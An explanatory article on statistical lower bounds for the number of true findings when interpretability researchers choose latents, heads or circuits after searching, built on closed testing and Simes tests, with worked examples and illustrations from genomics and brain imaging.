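# Lower bounds on the number of true findings when interpretability researchers choose features and circuits after searching

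## Reporting a few findings out of many candidates

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers design a network's training process but not the mechanisms it learns, so researchers have to work out afterwards how, for example, a language model recalls a capital city. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. There can be tens of thousands of parts, and a publication may discuss only a handful. Geneticists and brain researchers have long faced the same situation, which statisticians call multiple testing. A statistical method called closed testing gives a lower bound on how many of the reported findings are true, and the bound holds however the researcher picked them.

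A researcher looking for sentiment in a language model might use a tool that splits the activity of one layer into 32,000 signals, called latents. She runs a few thousand film reviews through the model and computes how closely each latent's activity follows the reviewer's verdict. Several hundred latents correlate with it. She reads the sentences that activate the most strongly correlated ones, notices that six seem to concern disappointment, and writes a paper about those six. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes a search of this size and warns that most of the several hundred may be false positives. He writes that researchers often pick latents that "look interpretable", set arbitrary thresholds, or report correlations without allowing for the number they tried.

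### The parts of a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. A series of layers then updates these numbers.

An attention head is a unit inside a layer that moves information from one token's position to another's. In one much-studied test, a model has to finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here "Mary" is the right next word, and certain heads copy that name to the end of the sentence. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

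An edge carries the output of one component into another, such as from a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 9. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. There are so many because each head has three inputs, and each input receives the output of everything in the earlier layers.

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and edges to which researchers attribute a task. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) gives the example of an image model whose circuit for "crocodile" might combine filters for scales, sharp teeth and long snouts.

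Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to study. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises total activity, so only a few directions are active at a time. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder latent. One latent might respond to a particular word, and another to a grammatical construction.

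Researchers measure what a component does by changing its activation and seeing how the output changes. Ablating a head or latent sets its activation to zero or to a reference average, while patching replaces it with the activation from another input. With the sentence about Mary, a researcher might run a corrupted version with different names, copy one head's activation from the original run into the corrupted one, and check how much of the preference for "Mary" returns. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) scores this as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is the margin by which the model favours the right name. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the preference, and 1 means it restored all of it.

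A candidate is a part of a network that a search could have reported, such as a head, edge or latent. The researcher chooses a set S of candidates to report, possibly after seeing all the results. Each candidate has a null hypothesis, which is that it does not have the stated effect. A true finding is a reported candidate whose null hypothesis is false.

The words "stated effect" matter because one latent can have several null hypotheses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that researchers usually find latents by association and then use them for interventions. In an example they selected after their main analyses, Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first by association barely changed that probability, while ablating the one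 that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. A latent can therefore be a true finding about association but nearly useless as a finding about intervention.

### Chance findings and error rates

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as strong as the one observed. If researchers screen 1,000 candidates with no effect and keep those with a p-value below 0.05, about 50 will pass on average. With 32,000 latents, the expected number is 1,600. These averages hold even if the candidates are correlated, but correlation changes the spread around them. If the 1,000 candidates are independent, the number that pass will usually be between 36 and 64. If their results rise and fall together, almost none might pass on one set of prompts and several hundred on the next.

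The best of these chance findings can look very good. Among 1,000 independent candidates with no effect, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.001 is 63%. Reporting results because they looked strong also exaggerates effect sizes. This selection bias is worst when the signal is weak. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets and took the candidate with the highest measurement in each. They then computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, 78% of the time with medium signals, and 89% of the time with strong ones.

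One way to measure errors across a whole search is the familywise error rate, the probability that a procedure declares at least one false finding. The simplest method for limiting it to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, each needs a p-value below 0.00005, a threshold so strict that many real effects will fail to meet it.

The false discovery proportion is the share of false findings in one reported set. Nobody knows its value in a real study. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repetitions of the study, and some procedures can keep that average within a limit. The most popular, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values of all m candidates from smallest to largest. For a limit of 10%, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m and reports the first k candidates as findings.

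### Picking from the list

A familywise guarantee still holds if the researcher drops findings from the list, because if a list contains no false findings, neither does any part of it. The guarantee doesn't cover anything she adds. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, observe that exploratory researchers need more freedom than this. A researcher who sees a common theme in the candidates ranked second, third and fourth may want to follow those up, ignore the top one, and perhaps include the last because it fits.

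A false discovery rate guarantee no longer holds when a researcher drops some of the declared findings and reports the rest. Suppose she screens 1,000 latents using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a limit of 10%, and it yields 100 discoveries, of which 10 are false. She reports only the 10 that fit her story about disappointment. These may be the 10 false ones, in which case every finding in her paper is wrong even though the procedure worked as intended.

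This can happen without unusually bad luck. With 100 declarations out of 1,000, the cut-off for a p-value is 0.01, which is 200 times as lenient as Bonferroni's. The 90 true findings, perhaps latents for words like "wonderful" and "awful", make the cut-off this lenient, and the same cut-off applies to every other latent. If no latent in the model tracks disappointment, any latent declared to track it is a false finding.

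Other fields have the same problem. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), on brain imaging, warns that the false discovery rate guarantee covers all tests together and that the error rate within a subset can approach 100%. In genomics, *Tree-based differential testing using inferential uncertainty for RNA-seq* compared several methods and found inflated false discovery rates among the results that one method reported and another did not. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman (2021), in *Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots*, trace the same problem to the common practice of filtering a list of significant genes by effect size.

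Two papers offer partial repairs. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018) builds the researcher's filter into the procedure, which then sets its cut-off according to what the filter lets through. The filter can be black-box software, but it has to be a rule that someone can run. In *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) construct procedures that return a collection of sets and control the false discovery rate whichever of them the researcher chooses. This guarantee does not extend to sets outside the collection. When they applied their approach to the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the versions they studied added no useful freedom unless the procedure had declared every candidate a finding.

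### Allowing for the selection

The most straightforward remedy is to test on fresh data. The researcher explores one set of prompts however she likes, chooses her six latents, and tests only those on prompts she didn't use to choose them. Guo and colleagues do this, with 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. The main drawback is that the prompts used for selection contribute nothing to the test. A researcher who dislikes the result and chooses again also needs a new set of test prompts.

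Conditional selective inference uses the same data to select a candidate and to test it, and corrects for this by comparing the result only with datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose the winning candidate scores 3.0 standard errors above zero and the runner-up 2.9. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.001. But the winner was tested only because it beat 2.9, and 72% of chance scores above 2.9 are also above 3.0, so the corrected p-value is 0.72. If the runner-up had scored 1.0, the corrected p-value would be 0.009. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) applies this method to image regions selected by a model's attention, and *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) applies it to parts of a graph that an algorithm marks as important. In both cases an algorithm made the selection, so a statistician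 can work out which other datasets would have produced the same one. As Neufeld and colleagues note, an ad hoc and unrecorded exploration is unlikely to qualify. Nobody can specify all the datasets that would have led a person reading example sentences to the same hypothesis.

Goeman and Solari reverse the usual procedure, in which the researcher sets an error rate and gets back a list of findings. In their approach, the researcher chooses a list S by any means, and closed testing, which combines tests of groups of hypotheses, gives a number d(S), the true-finding bound. With 95% confidence, S contains at least d(S) true findings, and this holds for all possible sets at once. For example, GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10^43 different sets, and in at least 95% of studies the bounds for all of them are correct together. The researcher can therefore try as many sets as she likes and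 report the one she prefers without invalidating its bound.

If d(S) is 4 for the six disappointment latents, at least four of them are true findings, though the bound does not identify which ones. The bound does not guarantee any true findings among the six if d(S) is 0. The method's one firm requirement is that the candidates form a finite list that the researcher could have written down before looking at the results.

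Neufeld and colleagues object to simultaneous guarantees of this kind. They simulated a contest in which one candidate had a real effect and the others had none, and used Bonferroni intervals, which cover all candidates at once with 90% confidence. The winner's interval contained its true value in 98% of all datasets, but in only 81% of those where a wrong candidate won. The errors are concentrated in studies where the selection went wrong, which are the ones readers would most like to be warned about. They conclude that a guarantee should hold given the selection, but grant that this requirement can leave hardly any power. Fresh data meet that standard, so the objection supports using fresh data wherever a researcher can get them. It gives much less support to conditioning on the selection rule when the choice came from a person's judgement, since there is no rule to condition on.

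### Bounds for reported circuits

A true-finding bound seems a natural safeguard for a reported circuit, because the candidates are finite in number and the researcher has enormous freedom to choose among them. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 Small with many combinations of defensible settings, all taken from published code, and 7,561 of them yielded a usable circuit for the task with Mary and John. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. That is far more than chance would produce, so the circuits carry some information, but an analyst who wanted a particular kind of circuit would have had many to choose from.

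These bounds can be difficult to apply to neural networks. The parts of a network feed into one another, and researchers test them on the same prompts, so their p-values are not independent. Changing the ablation method or output measure also changes the null hypotheses themselves, and no bound over sets of candidates accounts for that choice. A circuit is also a claim that parts work together, which a count of individually effective edges may not capture.

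As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a true-finding bound for circuits. The closest work offers other guarantees. Asiaee gives confidence intervals for patching effects that stay valid as results come in, and recommends the Bonferroni correction for researchers who scan many components and report the best one. He proposes controlling the false discovery rate as a next step, and Enkhbayar offers that control for latents. Anani and colleagues rerun a discovery algorithm on random subsets of its input data and certify the components whose inclusion in the circuit, or exclusion from it, would survive a limited number of changes to the data. A component can pass this test because the algorithm makes the same mistake every time, so the number of stable components is not a count of true findings. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists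 multiple-testing methods for validating circuits as something statisticians could still develop.

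## How closed testing bounds the true findings in any chosen set

Evidence can show that at least one candidate in a group has an effect even when it is too weak to show which one. Suppose five latents each have a p-value of 0.03. Any one of these results could easily be due to chance, but if the five were independent and none had an effect, the probability of getting five p-values this small would be about 1 in 40 million. Closed testing gets its bounds by testing every possible group of candidates for this kind of evidence.

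### Testing every group

The intersection hypothesis for a group is that every null hypothesis in the group is true, so a single real effect makes it false. Three latents X, Y and Z have seven intersection hypotheses: one for each latent, one for each pair and one for all three. In general, m candidates have 2^m − 1 intersection hypotheses.

Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced closed testing in 1976. The researcher first applies a local test to each intersection hypothesis. This can be any test that rejects a true intersection hypothesis with probability at most α, usually 5%. Closed testing then rejects a group, meaning its intersection hypothesis, only if the local test rejects that group and every larger group that contains it. For example, closed testing rejects X only if the local test rejects X, XY, XZ and XYZ.

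Statisticians mostly used closed testing to identify single candidates while limiting the familywise error rate, and they treated the rejections of larger groups as a means to that end. Goeman and Solari give an example of the information this loses. The local tests reject every group except Y alone and Z alone. Closed testing therefore rejects X, which is a finding in the usual sense, and also rejects the pair YZ without rejecting either member. The rejection of YZ is called non-consonant because there is enough evidence that the pair contains an effect, but not enough to tell which member has it. A familywise analysis would report only X.

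The true-finding bound makes use of these rejections:

d(S) = |S| − (size of the largest unrejected group inside S)

Here |S| is the number of candidates in S, and an unrejected group is one that closed testing does not reject. The tests do not rule out that such a group consists entirely of chance findings, so the size of the largest unrejected group inside S is the greatest number of false findings that S might contain. If the researcher reports Y and Z, the largest unrejected groups are Y alone and Z alone, so d(S) = 2 − 1 = 1. If she reports all three latents, d(S) = 3 − 1 = 2.

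### Why all the bounds are correct at once

Let T be the group of all candidates whose null hypotheses are true. Nobody knows which candidates belong to T, but its intersection hypothesis is true by definition, so the local test rejects it with probability at most 5%.

Suppose that the local test does not reject T, and take any chosen set S. The false findings in S are the candidates that belong to both S and T. Call this group F. Because T contains F, closed testing could reject F only if the local test had rejected T, which it did not. So F is an unrejected group inside S, and the largest unrejected group inside S has at least as many members as F. It follows that

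true findings in S = |S| − |F| ≥ |S| − (size of the largest unrejected group inside S) = d(S).

If F is empty, every finding in S is true and the inequality still holds. The argument does not depend on how anyone chose S. Whenever the local test does not reject T, the inequality holds for every set, so all the bounds are simultaneously correct with probability at least 95%.

One guarantee can cover the 2 × 10^43 sets of heads in GPT-2 Small without a correction for that many tests because the proof requires only the test of T to be correct. Many of the other local tests may be wrong, and the researcher's choices don't affect which candidates belong to T. In the unlucky studies where the local test rejects T, nothing limits how many of the bounds are too high, or by how much.

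Durand (2025), in *Fast confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion*, traces the first bounds for arbitrary sets to work that Genovese and Wasserman published in 2006 without reference to closed testing. They treated every group that the local test did not reject as a possible T, counted the members of S outside each of these groups, and took the smallest count. Hemerik (2026), in the textbook *Multiple Testing*, proves that this count always equals d(S). Their version is perhaps more intuitive, because the bound is the worst case among the possibilities for T that the data do not rule out.

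### The Simes test

The size of the bounds depends on the local test. The simplest option is a Bonferroni test, which rejects a group of k candidates if its smallest p-value is at most α/k. Hemerik shows that this choice produces no non-consonant rejections, meaning that whenever closed testing rejects a group, it also rejects the candidate with the smallest p-value in that group. The bound d(S) is then the number of candidates in S that Holm's method, a slightly more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction, declares to be findings.

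The Simes test sorts the k p-values in a group and compares the smallest with α/k, the second smallest with 2α/k, and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. It rejects the group if any p-value is at or below its threshold. Several moderately small p-values can therefore lead to rejection, even if none would pass a Bonferroni test.

Goeman, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, describe a pattern of four p-values where this makes a difference. For example, candidates A, B, C and D could have p-values of 0.026, 0.030, 0.033 and 0.40, respectively, with α set to 0.05.

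| Group size | Simes thresholds | Local test rejects | Local test does not reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375, 0.05 | ABCD | – |
| 3 | 0.0167, 0.0333, 0.05 | ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | – |
| 2 | 0.025, 0.05 | AB, AC, BC | AD, BD, CD |
| 1 | 0.05 | A, B, C | D |

The local test rejects A, but closed testing does not, because the local test fails to reject AD, which contains A. The same is true of B and C. Closed testing rejects the pairs AB, AC and BC, because the local test rejects each of them and every larger group. So if the researcher reports A, B and C, the largest unrejected group among them has one member, and d(S) = 3 − 1 = 2. With 95% confidence, at least two of the three are true findings, but she can't name even one of them. With Bonferroni tests the bound would be 0, since no p-value is below 0.0125.

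The bound also depends on which candidates are chosen together. It is 1 for the set containing A and B, and 0 for the set containing A and D.

### A shortcut for many candidates

Goeman and Solari estimate that testing every group is feasible for up to 20 or 30 candidates. For larger searches that use Simes tests, Goeman and colleagues found a shortcut that gives exactly the same bounds.

The calculation starts with h, the size of the largest group of candidates that the Simes test does not reject. Finding h requires only one test for each group size i, on the group with the i largest p-values. If the test rejects this group, it also rejects every other group of that size, because their sorted p-values are no larger at any position. In the example, the two largest p-values are 0.033 and 0.40, and both miss their thresholds of 0.025 and 0.05. The three largest are 0.030, 0.033 and 0.40, and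 the middle one just meets its threshold of 0.0333. The test rejects all four as well, so h = 2. The search as a whole therefore contains at least m − h true findings, which here is 4 − 2 = 2.

Once h is known, closed testing rejects a group exactly when, for some whole number u, at least u of its members have p-values of uα/h or less. This is the Simes test with h in place of the group's own size. It uses h because the local test rejects every group bigger than h, and the hardest remaining groups to reject are those made by adding members with the largest available p-values to the original group until it reaches size h.

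The bound follows from asking how many candidates the researcher would have to remove from S to leave an unrejected group. For each u, fewer than u of the remaining candidates may satisfy h·p ≤ u·α. If n of the candidates in S satisfy it, she has to remove at least n − (u − 1) of them. The most demanding value of u determines how many must go, and removing that many of the smallest p-values satisfies the requirement for every other u as well. Therefore

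d(S) = max over u of [1 − u + #{i in S : h·pᵢ ≤ u·α}], for u = 1, …, |S|,

where # stands for the number of candidates that meet the condition.

For A, B and C, the values of h·p are 0.052, 0.060 and 0.066. With u = 1, the threshold is 0.05, none qualifies, and the expression is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. With u = 2, the threshold is 0.10, all three qualify, and the expression is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. With u = 3, the expression falls to 1. The maximum is 2, as before.

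Computing h takes roughly m log m steps, and the researcher needs to do it only once. After that, computing the bound for a set takes time proportional to the set's size, so she can try one set after another even with tens of thousands of candidates. The R package hommel implements the method.

By the same formula, choosing latents after the search means that smaller p-values are needed to reach a given bound. Suppose a search of 1,000 latents gives h = 950, and the researcher reports six latents that seem to concern disappointment. The bound is at least 1 if all six p-values are at most 0.00032, which is 6 × 0.05/950, and at least 4 if all six are at most 0.00016. It is 6 only if all six are at most 0.00005. If she had named these six before looking at any results and tested nothing else, six p-values of 0.05 would have given a bound of 6, because every local test would reject.

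### The link with Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same thresholds as the Simes test. Goeman and colleagues show that when both use the same α, Benjamini–Hochberg declares at least one finding exactly when d(S) is above 0 for some set S. The bound for a set is never higher than the number of its members that Benjamini–Hochberg declares, so adding undeclared candidates to S cannot raise the bound. In the example with four p-values, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% declares A, B and C, and the bound for these three is 2.

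A researcher who wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of her findings are false can run Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%. The bound for the resulting list will be at least that good. She can still drop candidates from the list and compute a new bound for the rest.

If the ten latents that the researcher picked from a Benjamini–Hochberg list of 100 have p-values just below that list's cut-off of 0.01, and h is again 950, the most lenient threshold in the formula for a set of ten is 10 × 0.05/950, or about 0.0005. All ten p-values are far above this, so d(S) = 0. Readers of her paper would see that closed testing does not guarantee any true findings among the ten.

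Blanchard, Neuvial and Roquain (2019), in *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control*, compare the two kinds of guarantee on data from leukaemia patients, looking for genes whose activity differed between those with and without a certain mutation. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% selected 163 of more than 12,000 genes. A bound based on the Simes test guaranteed, with 90% confidence, only that at most 48% of the 163 were false findings. This doesn't contradict the 5%, which limits only the average proportion of false findings.

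Keeping only the 151 genes with large differences breaks the false discovery rate guarantee, but the lower bound on the number of true findings still holds. At least 79 of the 151 were true findings. The bound was 62 for the 124 genes that differed in one direction and 1 for the 27 that differed in the other. These two bounds add up to 63, which is 16 less than 79. The 16 are non-consonant, meaning that the combined set provides evidence for them but does not show which of the two groups they belong to.

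### What happens as candidates multiply

When the method first appeared, some statisticians doubted that it would work for large searches. Meinshausen (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, simulated searches with ten real effects and a growing number of candidates that had no effect. The bound on the total number of true findings was very good with a few dozen candidates but fell quickly once there were hundreds. He attributed this to the enormous number of sets the bound has to cover.

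The proof does not depend on the number of sets, which suggests a different explanation. Meinshausen appears to have used Fisher's method as the local test. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values in a group, and ten strong results make little difference to a sum over hundreds of null ones. With Simes tests at α = 0.05, the bound for the whole search in his simulation would be at least 9, however many candidates there were. He gave each of the ten real effects a p-value of at most 0.1/m. Since h cannot exceed m, all ten satisfy h·p ≤ 0.1, the condition for u = 2, so the bound is at least 1 − 2 + 10 = 9.

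Goeman and colleagues prove a more general result for independent p-values, assuming that the share of candidates with real effects stays constant as the search grows. At α = 0.05, the result requires the search to produce more than 20 times as many p-values below some cut-off as chance alone would. For example, more than 2% of all p-values might fall below 0.001. If this condition holds, h stays below m by a margin that grows in proportion to the search. A stricter version of the condition ensures that there are sets with a guaranteed low share of false findings, and that these sets also grow in proportion to the search. Meanwhile, the candidates that closed testing can reject individually become a negligible fraction of the total, so almost everything the method can establish in a very large search is non-consonant.

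One dataset in Hemerik's textbook records the activity of 4,088 genes in 71 samples of a bacterium, and is used to find genes related to vitamin B2 production. The Bonferroni correction rejects 53 individual hypotheses, and closed testing with Simes tests rejects 54. But closed testing also gives a lower bound of 104 true findings among all the genes, and of 90 among the 100 genes with the smallest p-values. In a second dataset, on property sales, the bounds added nothing to the individual rejections.

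Goeman and colleagues also show that the guaranteed share of true findings in a set approaches the actual share as the number of candidates and the amount of data both grow, but only for sets that make up a fixed proportion of all candidates. The result does not cover a selection as small as six latents out of 32,000, where the guaranteed share can remain far below the actual one.

### Whether another method could do better

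Statisticians have also constructed simultaneous bounds without starting from closed testing. Blanchard and colleagues begin with a limited collection of sets, called a reference family. They compute a maximum number of false findings for each reference set, so that all the maximums hold together with the required confidence. They then extend these to any other set S. If a reference set contains at most 3 false findings and S has 5 members outside it, S contains at most 8. They repeat this for every reference set and use the lowest total as the upper bound on false findings in S.

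This is useful when a researcher knows roughly what shape her findings will take. Blanchard and colleagues used runs of neighbouring genes as reference sets on one chromosome in the leukaemia data. Their lower bounds were 6 true findings in a stretch of 80 genes and 1 in a stretch of 20, whereas bounds built from the ordering of the p-values were 0 for both. They offer this only as an illustration, because the calculation assumed that the genes were independent.

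Their basic Simes bound comes from reference sets of the form "all candidates with p-values below kα/m", each with at most k − 1 false findings. For A, B and C, the best choice is k = 3, which gives a threshold of 0.0375. All three candidates fall below it and at most two of them are false, so the bound guarantees one true finding. Closed testing with the same Simes test guarantees two, because it can use h = 2 in the thresholds where the reference sets use m = 4.

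A general theorem implies that closed testing does at least as well here. In *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*, Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) consider every method that gives a confidence bound on the number or share of true findings, in one set or in many. They prove that each method either is a closed testing method or can be replaced by one whose bounds are never lower and sometimes higher. The theorem holds under any dependence between the candidates.

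Part of the improvement comes from simple logic. If a method guarantees at least 90 true findings among 100 genes, then any 20 of those genes include at least 10, because at most 80 true findings can be among the other 80 genes. If the method reports a bound of 0 for the 20 genes, that bound can be raised to 10. Goeman and colleagues call a method coherent if this kind of reasoning cannot raise any of its bounds, and closed testing is always coherent.

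The rest comes from turning the method into local tests, one for each group of candidates. Each test applies the method to its group alone and rejects the group if the bound is above 0. If every null hypothesis in the group is true, a bound above 0 is an error, and the method makes such errors with probability at most 5%, so the test is valid. Closed testing with these local tests gives bounds at least as high as the original ones, provided that adding candidates to a search never raises the bound for a set that was already in it. Nearly all published methods meet this condition.

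The theorem establishes what form a method should take, but it does not identify a single best method. A closed testing method cannot be improved in this sense if and only if none of its local tests can be, and many different local tests meet this condition. Fisher's method does better when many candidates have weak effects of similar size, and the Simes test does better when a few have stronger effects. The theorem also does not cover procedures that control the false discovery rate. Xu and colleagues extend closure to these procedures using e-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, and recover d(S) as a special case.

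### What the method assumes about dependence

Closed testing requires only that the local test of T rejects T with probability at most 5%. The candidates don't have to be independent, so the method can be used on neural networks, where they aren't. Any assumption about dependence comes from the local test, and a researcher who doubts that assumption can use a different test.

Goeman and Solari illustrate this with data from 22 men, asking which of ten body measurements, such as waist, height and forearm, help to predict a man's weight when the others are taken into account. Because body measurements are strongly correlated, they used F-tests, which allow for the correlations as part of an ordinary regression model. A standard selection algorithm had picked four measurements, all with p-values below 0.04. The lower bound on the number of true findings among these four was 1. It would have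 been 2 if the researchers had named the four in advance, so choosing freely lowered the bound by only 1. When two measurements are almost interchangeable, a researcher may be able to conclude that at least one of them matters without knowing which, and then needs to report both to be confident of a true finding.

The Simes test requires an assumption only about the p-values whose null hypotheses are true. Its validity doesn't depend on the other p-values or on how they relate to these. If the p-values in T are independent and uniformly distributed, the test rejects T with probability exactly α. *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) reports that Simes proved this case and, after checking some examples numerically, conjectured that the error rate would not exceed α under positive dependence. Later work confirmed the conjecture for a condition called positive regression dependence,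 which roughly means that when one p-value is larger, the others tend to be larger too. One-sided tests on normally distributed measurements satisfy it if none of the correlations is negative. Strong positive correlation makes the Simes test too conservative, and permutation calibration, which estimates the dependence from the data, can recover some of the lost power.

Negative correlations can push the error rate slightly above α. Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2022) prove in *Multiple testing under negative dependence* that, under a broad definition of negative dependence, a Simes test at 5% has an error rate of at most 5.6%, however many candidates there are. For two normally distributed measurements, earlier researchers found a rate of 5.01%. When some correlations are positive and others negative, which seems the most likely situation inside a network, no one has proved a useful limit for a Simes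 test at 5%. Statisticians have conjectured, but not proved, that the Simes test is valid for two-sided tests on normally distributed measurements.

If the p-values can depend on each other in any way, the Simes test's error rate for a group of k candidates can reach α multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. The multiplier is about 5.6 for 144 heads, which would turn 5% into 28%, and about 11 for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small. Hommel proposed dividing the Simes thresholds by this sum, which makes the test valid under any dependence. The Bonferroni test is valid without this adjustment.

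Both options reduce power. For the whole group ABCD, Hommel's thresholds are 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024. None of the four p-values meets its threshold, so closed testing rejects nothing.

| Local test | Dependence allowed among true null hypotheses | d(S) for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Independence | 2 |
| Simes | Independence or certain kinds of positive dependence | 2 |
| Simes with Hommel's correction | Any | 0 |
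| Bonferroni | Any | 0 |

A local test can also add up one score per candidate. *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2021) develops fast closed testing methods for such tests, including versions that can handle many kinds of dependence.

Hemerik considers the Simes test usually valid in practice and notes that it is hard to construct a case where it fails. Blanchard and colleagues object that the conditions for its validity are rarely met or provable in real applications. Both can be right, because a test can work well even where nobody can prove that it must. If a researcher's candidates are correlated, the actual confidence level of a Simes bound is probably close to the stated one, but she needs Bonferroni, Hommel's correction or a test designed for her data to guarantee the stated level.

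None of these tests can correct p-values that are individually wrong. If a researcher treats 1,000 near-identical prompts as 1,000 separate observations, each p-value may be far too small, and even a Bonferroni bound will then be too high. She also has to choose the local test before seeing the results. If she computes the bound with several tests and reports the highest, she makes a further selection that the proof does not cover.

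## Brain scans: bounds for regions chosen after the analysis

Researchers use true-finding bounds in brain imaging, where they choose regions after seeing the results and the measurements are strongly correlated. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often more than 100,000, and researchers test each voxel for a difference between two conditions, such as looking at photographs and resting. Each voxel is a candidate whose null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero, and researchers call the voxel active if that hypothesis is false.

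### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to identify each person's emotion. Each photograph appeared for ten seconds, followed by twelve seconds of rest. They compared the photograph and rest periods in 8,064 voxels, using a threshold of p < 0.001, which many published studies used at the time. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

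At a threshold of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 inactive voxels pass on average. Sixteen passing voxels is not very surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels pass or fail together. They also did not correct for the similarity between successive scans, which can make individual p-values too small.

When Bennett and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure or a familywise correction, no voxels remained significant, even with the error limit relaxed to 25%. Because of the link between Benjamini–Hochberg and the Simes test, the bound d(S) would also have been 0 for every set of voxels in the salmon. Interpretability researchers have since reported similar chance findings in networks with random weights.

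In the full article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies published in 2008 had corrected for multiple testing. The share ranged from 60% to 75% across five journals. At one conference poster session it was 9 out of 42.

### What a significant cluster guarantees

Correcting for a separate test at every voxel greatly reduces statistical power, so most researchers test clusters instead. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 270 of 388 studies did this. The researcher picks a cut-off for the test statistic, finds the connected groups of voxels above it, and compares the size of each group with the sizes that smooth random noise would produce. A real response usually spreads over many neighbouring voxels, so a cluster test can detect effects that are too weak to detect in any single voxel.

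The null hypothesis for a cluster is that none of its voxels is active, so rejecting it shows only that at least one voxel is active. In closed testing terms, the researcher has rejected a single intersection hypothesis.

This conclusion becomes less informative as clusters grow. In one study, 140 people listened to voices and to other sounds, and the largest cluster that responded differently to the two contained 40,094 voxels, nearly a quarter of all those tested. Its p-value was below 0.0001, but a researcher could conclude from the cluster test only that at least one of those voxels was active, somewhere in a region that ran from the front of the brain to the back. A cluster of 40 voxels with a much weaker p-value would have given more information about where the activity was. Brain researchers call this the spatial specificity paradox.

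Raising the cut-off to see which smaller clusters survive, then testing those clusters on the same data, is a form of selection bias, because the p-values of a cluster test assume that the researcher fixed the cut-off in advance. Starting with a lenient cut-off also causes problems. *Cluster failure revisited* reports that standard parametric cluster tests work well with a cut-off of p = 0.001 but produce too many false positives at cut-offs such as p = 0.01. Of the 270 studies in the survey, 142 used a cut-off more lenient than 0.001 or did not state one.

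### A guaranteed share for any cluster

*All-Resolutions Inference for brain imaging* (Rosenblatt, Finos and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single yes-or-no result with a lower bound on the share of active voxels. For any cluster S, the bound is d(S)/|S|, computed by closed testing with Simes tests, using the shortcut that makes it feasible for large searches. If the bound is high, the paradox disappears. If it is low, the researcher can look at parts of the cluster, or at single voxels, and get a valid bound for each. Finos, Goeman and colleagues (2018) released the method as an R package, *ARIbrain*.

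All-resolutions inference gives 95% confidence that at least 85% of the voxels in the 40,094-voxel cluster are active. Raising the cut-off on the test statistic from 3.2 to 4 leaves nine smaller clusters inside it. The bound is 98% for the largest (8,983 voxels) and 20% for the smallest (122 voxels). The 95% confidence applies to all ten bounds jointly.

The bound is sometimes 0 for a cluster that is significant in a cluster test. In the same data, clusters of 187 and 176 voxels had cluster p-values of 0.012 and 0.016, but all-resolutions inference gave a lower bound of 0 active voxels for both. A cluster test gains power by assuming that the noise has a certain smoothness, while the Simes bound does not use the voxels' locations.

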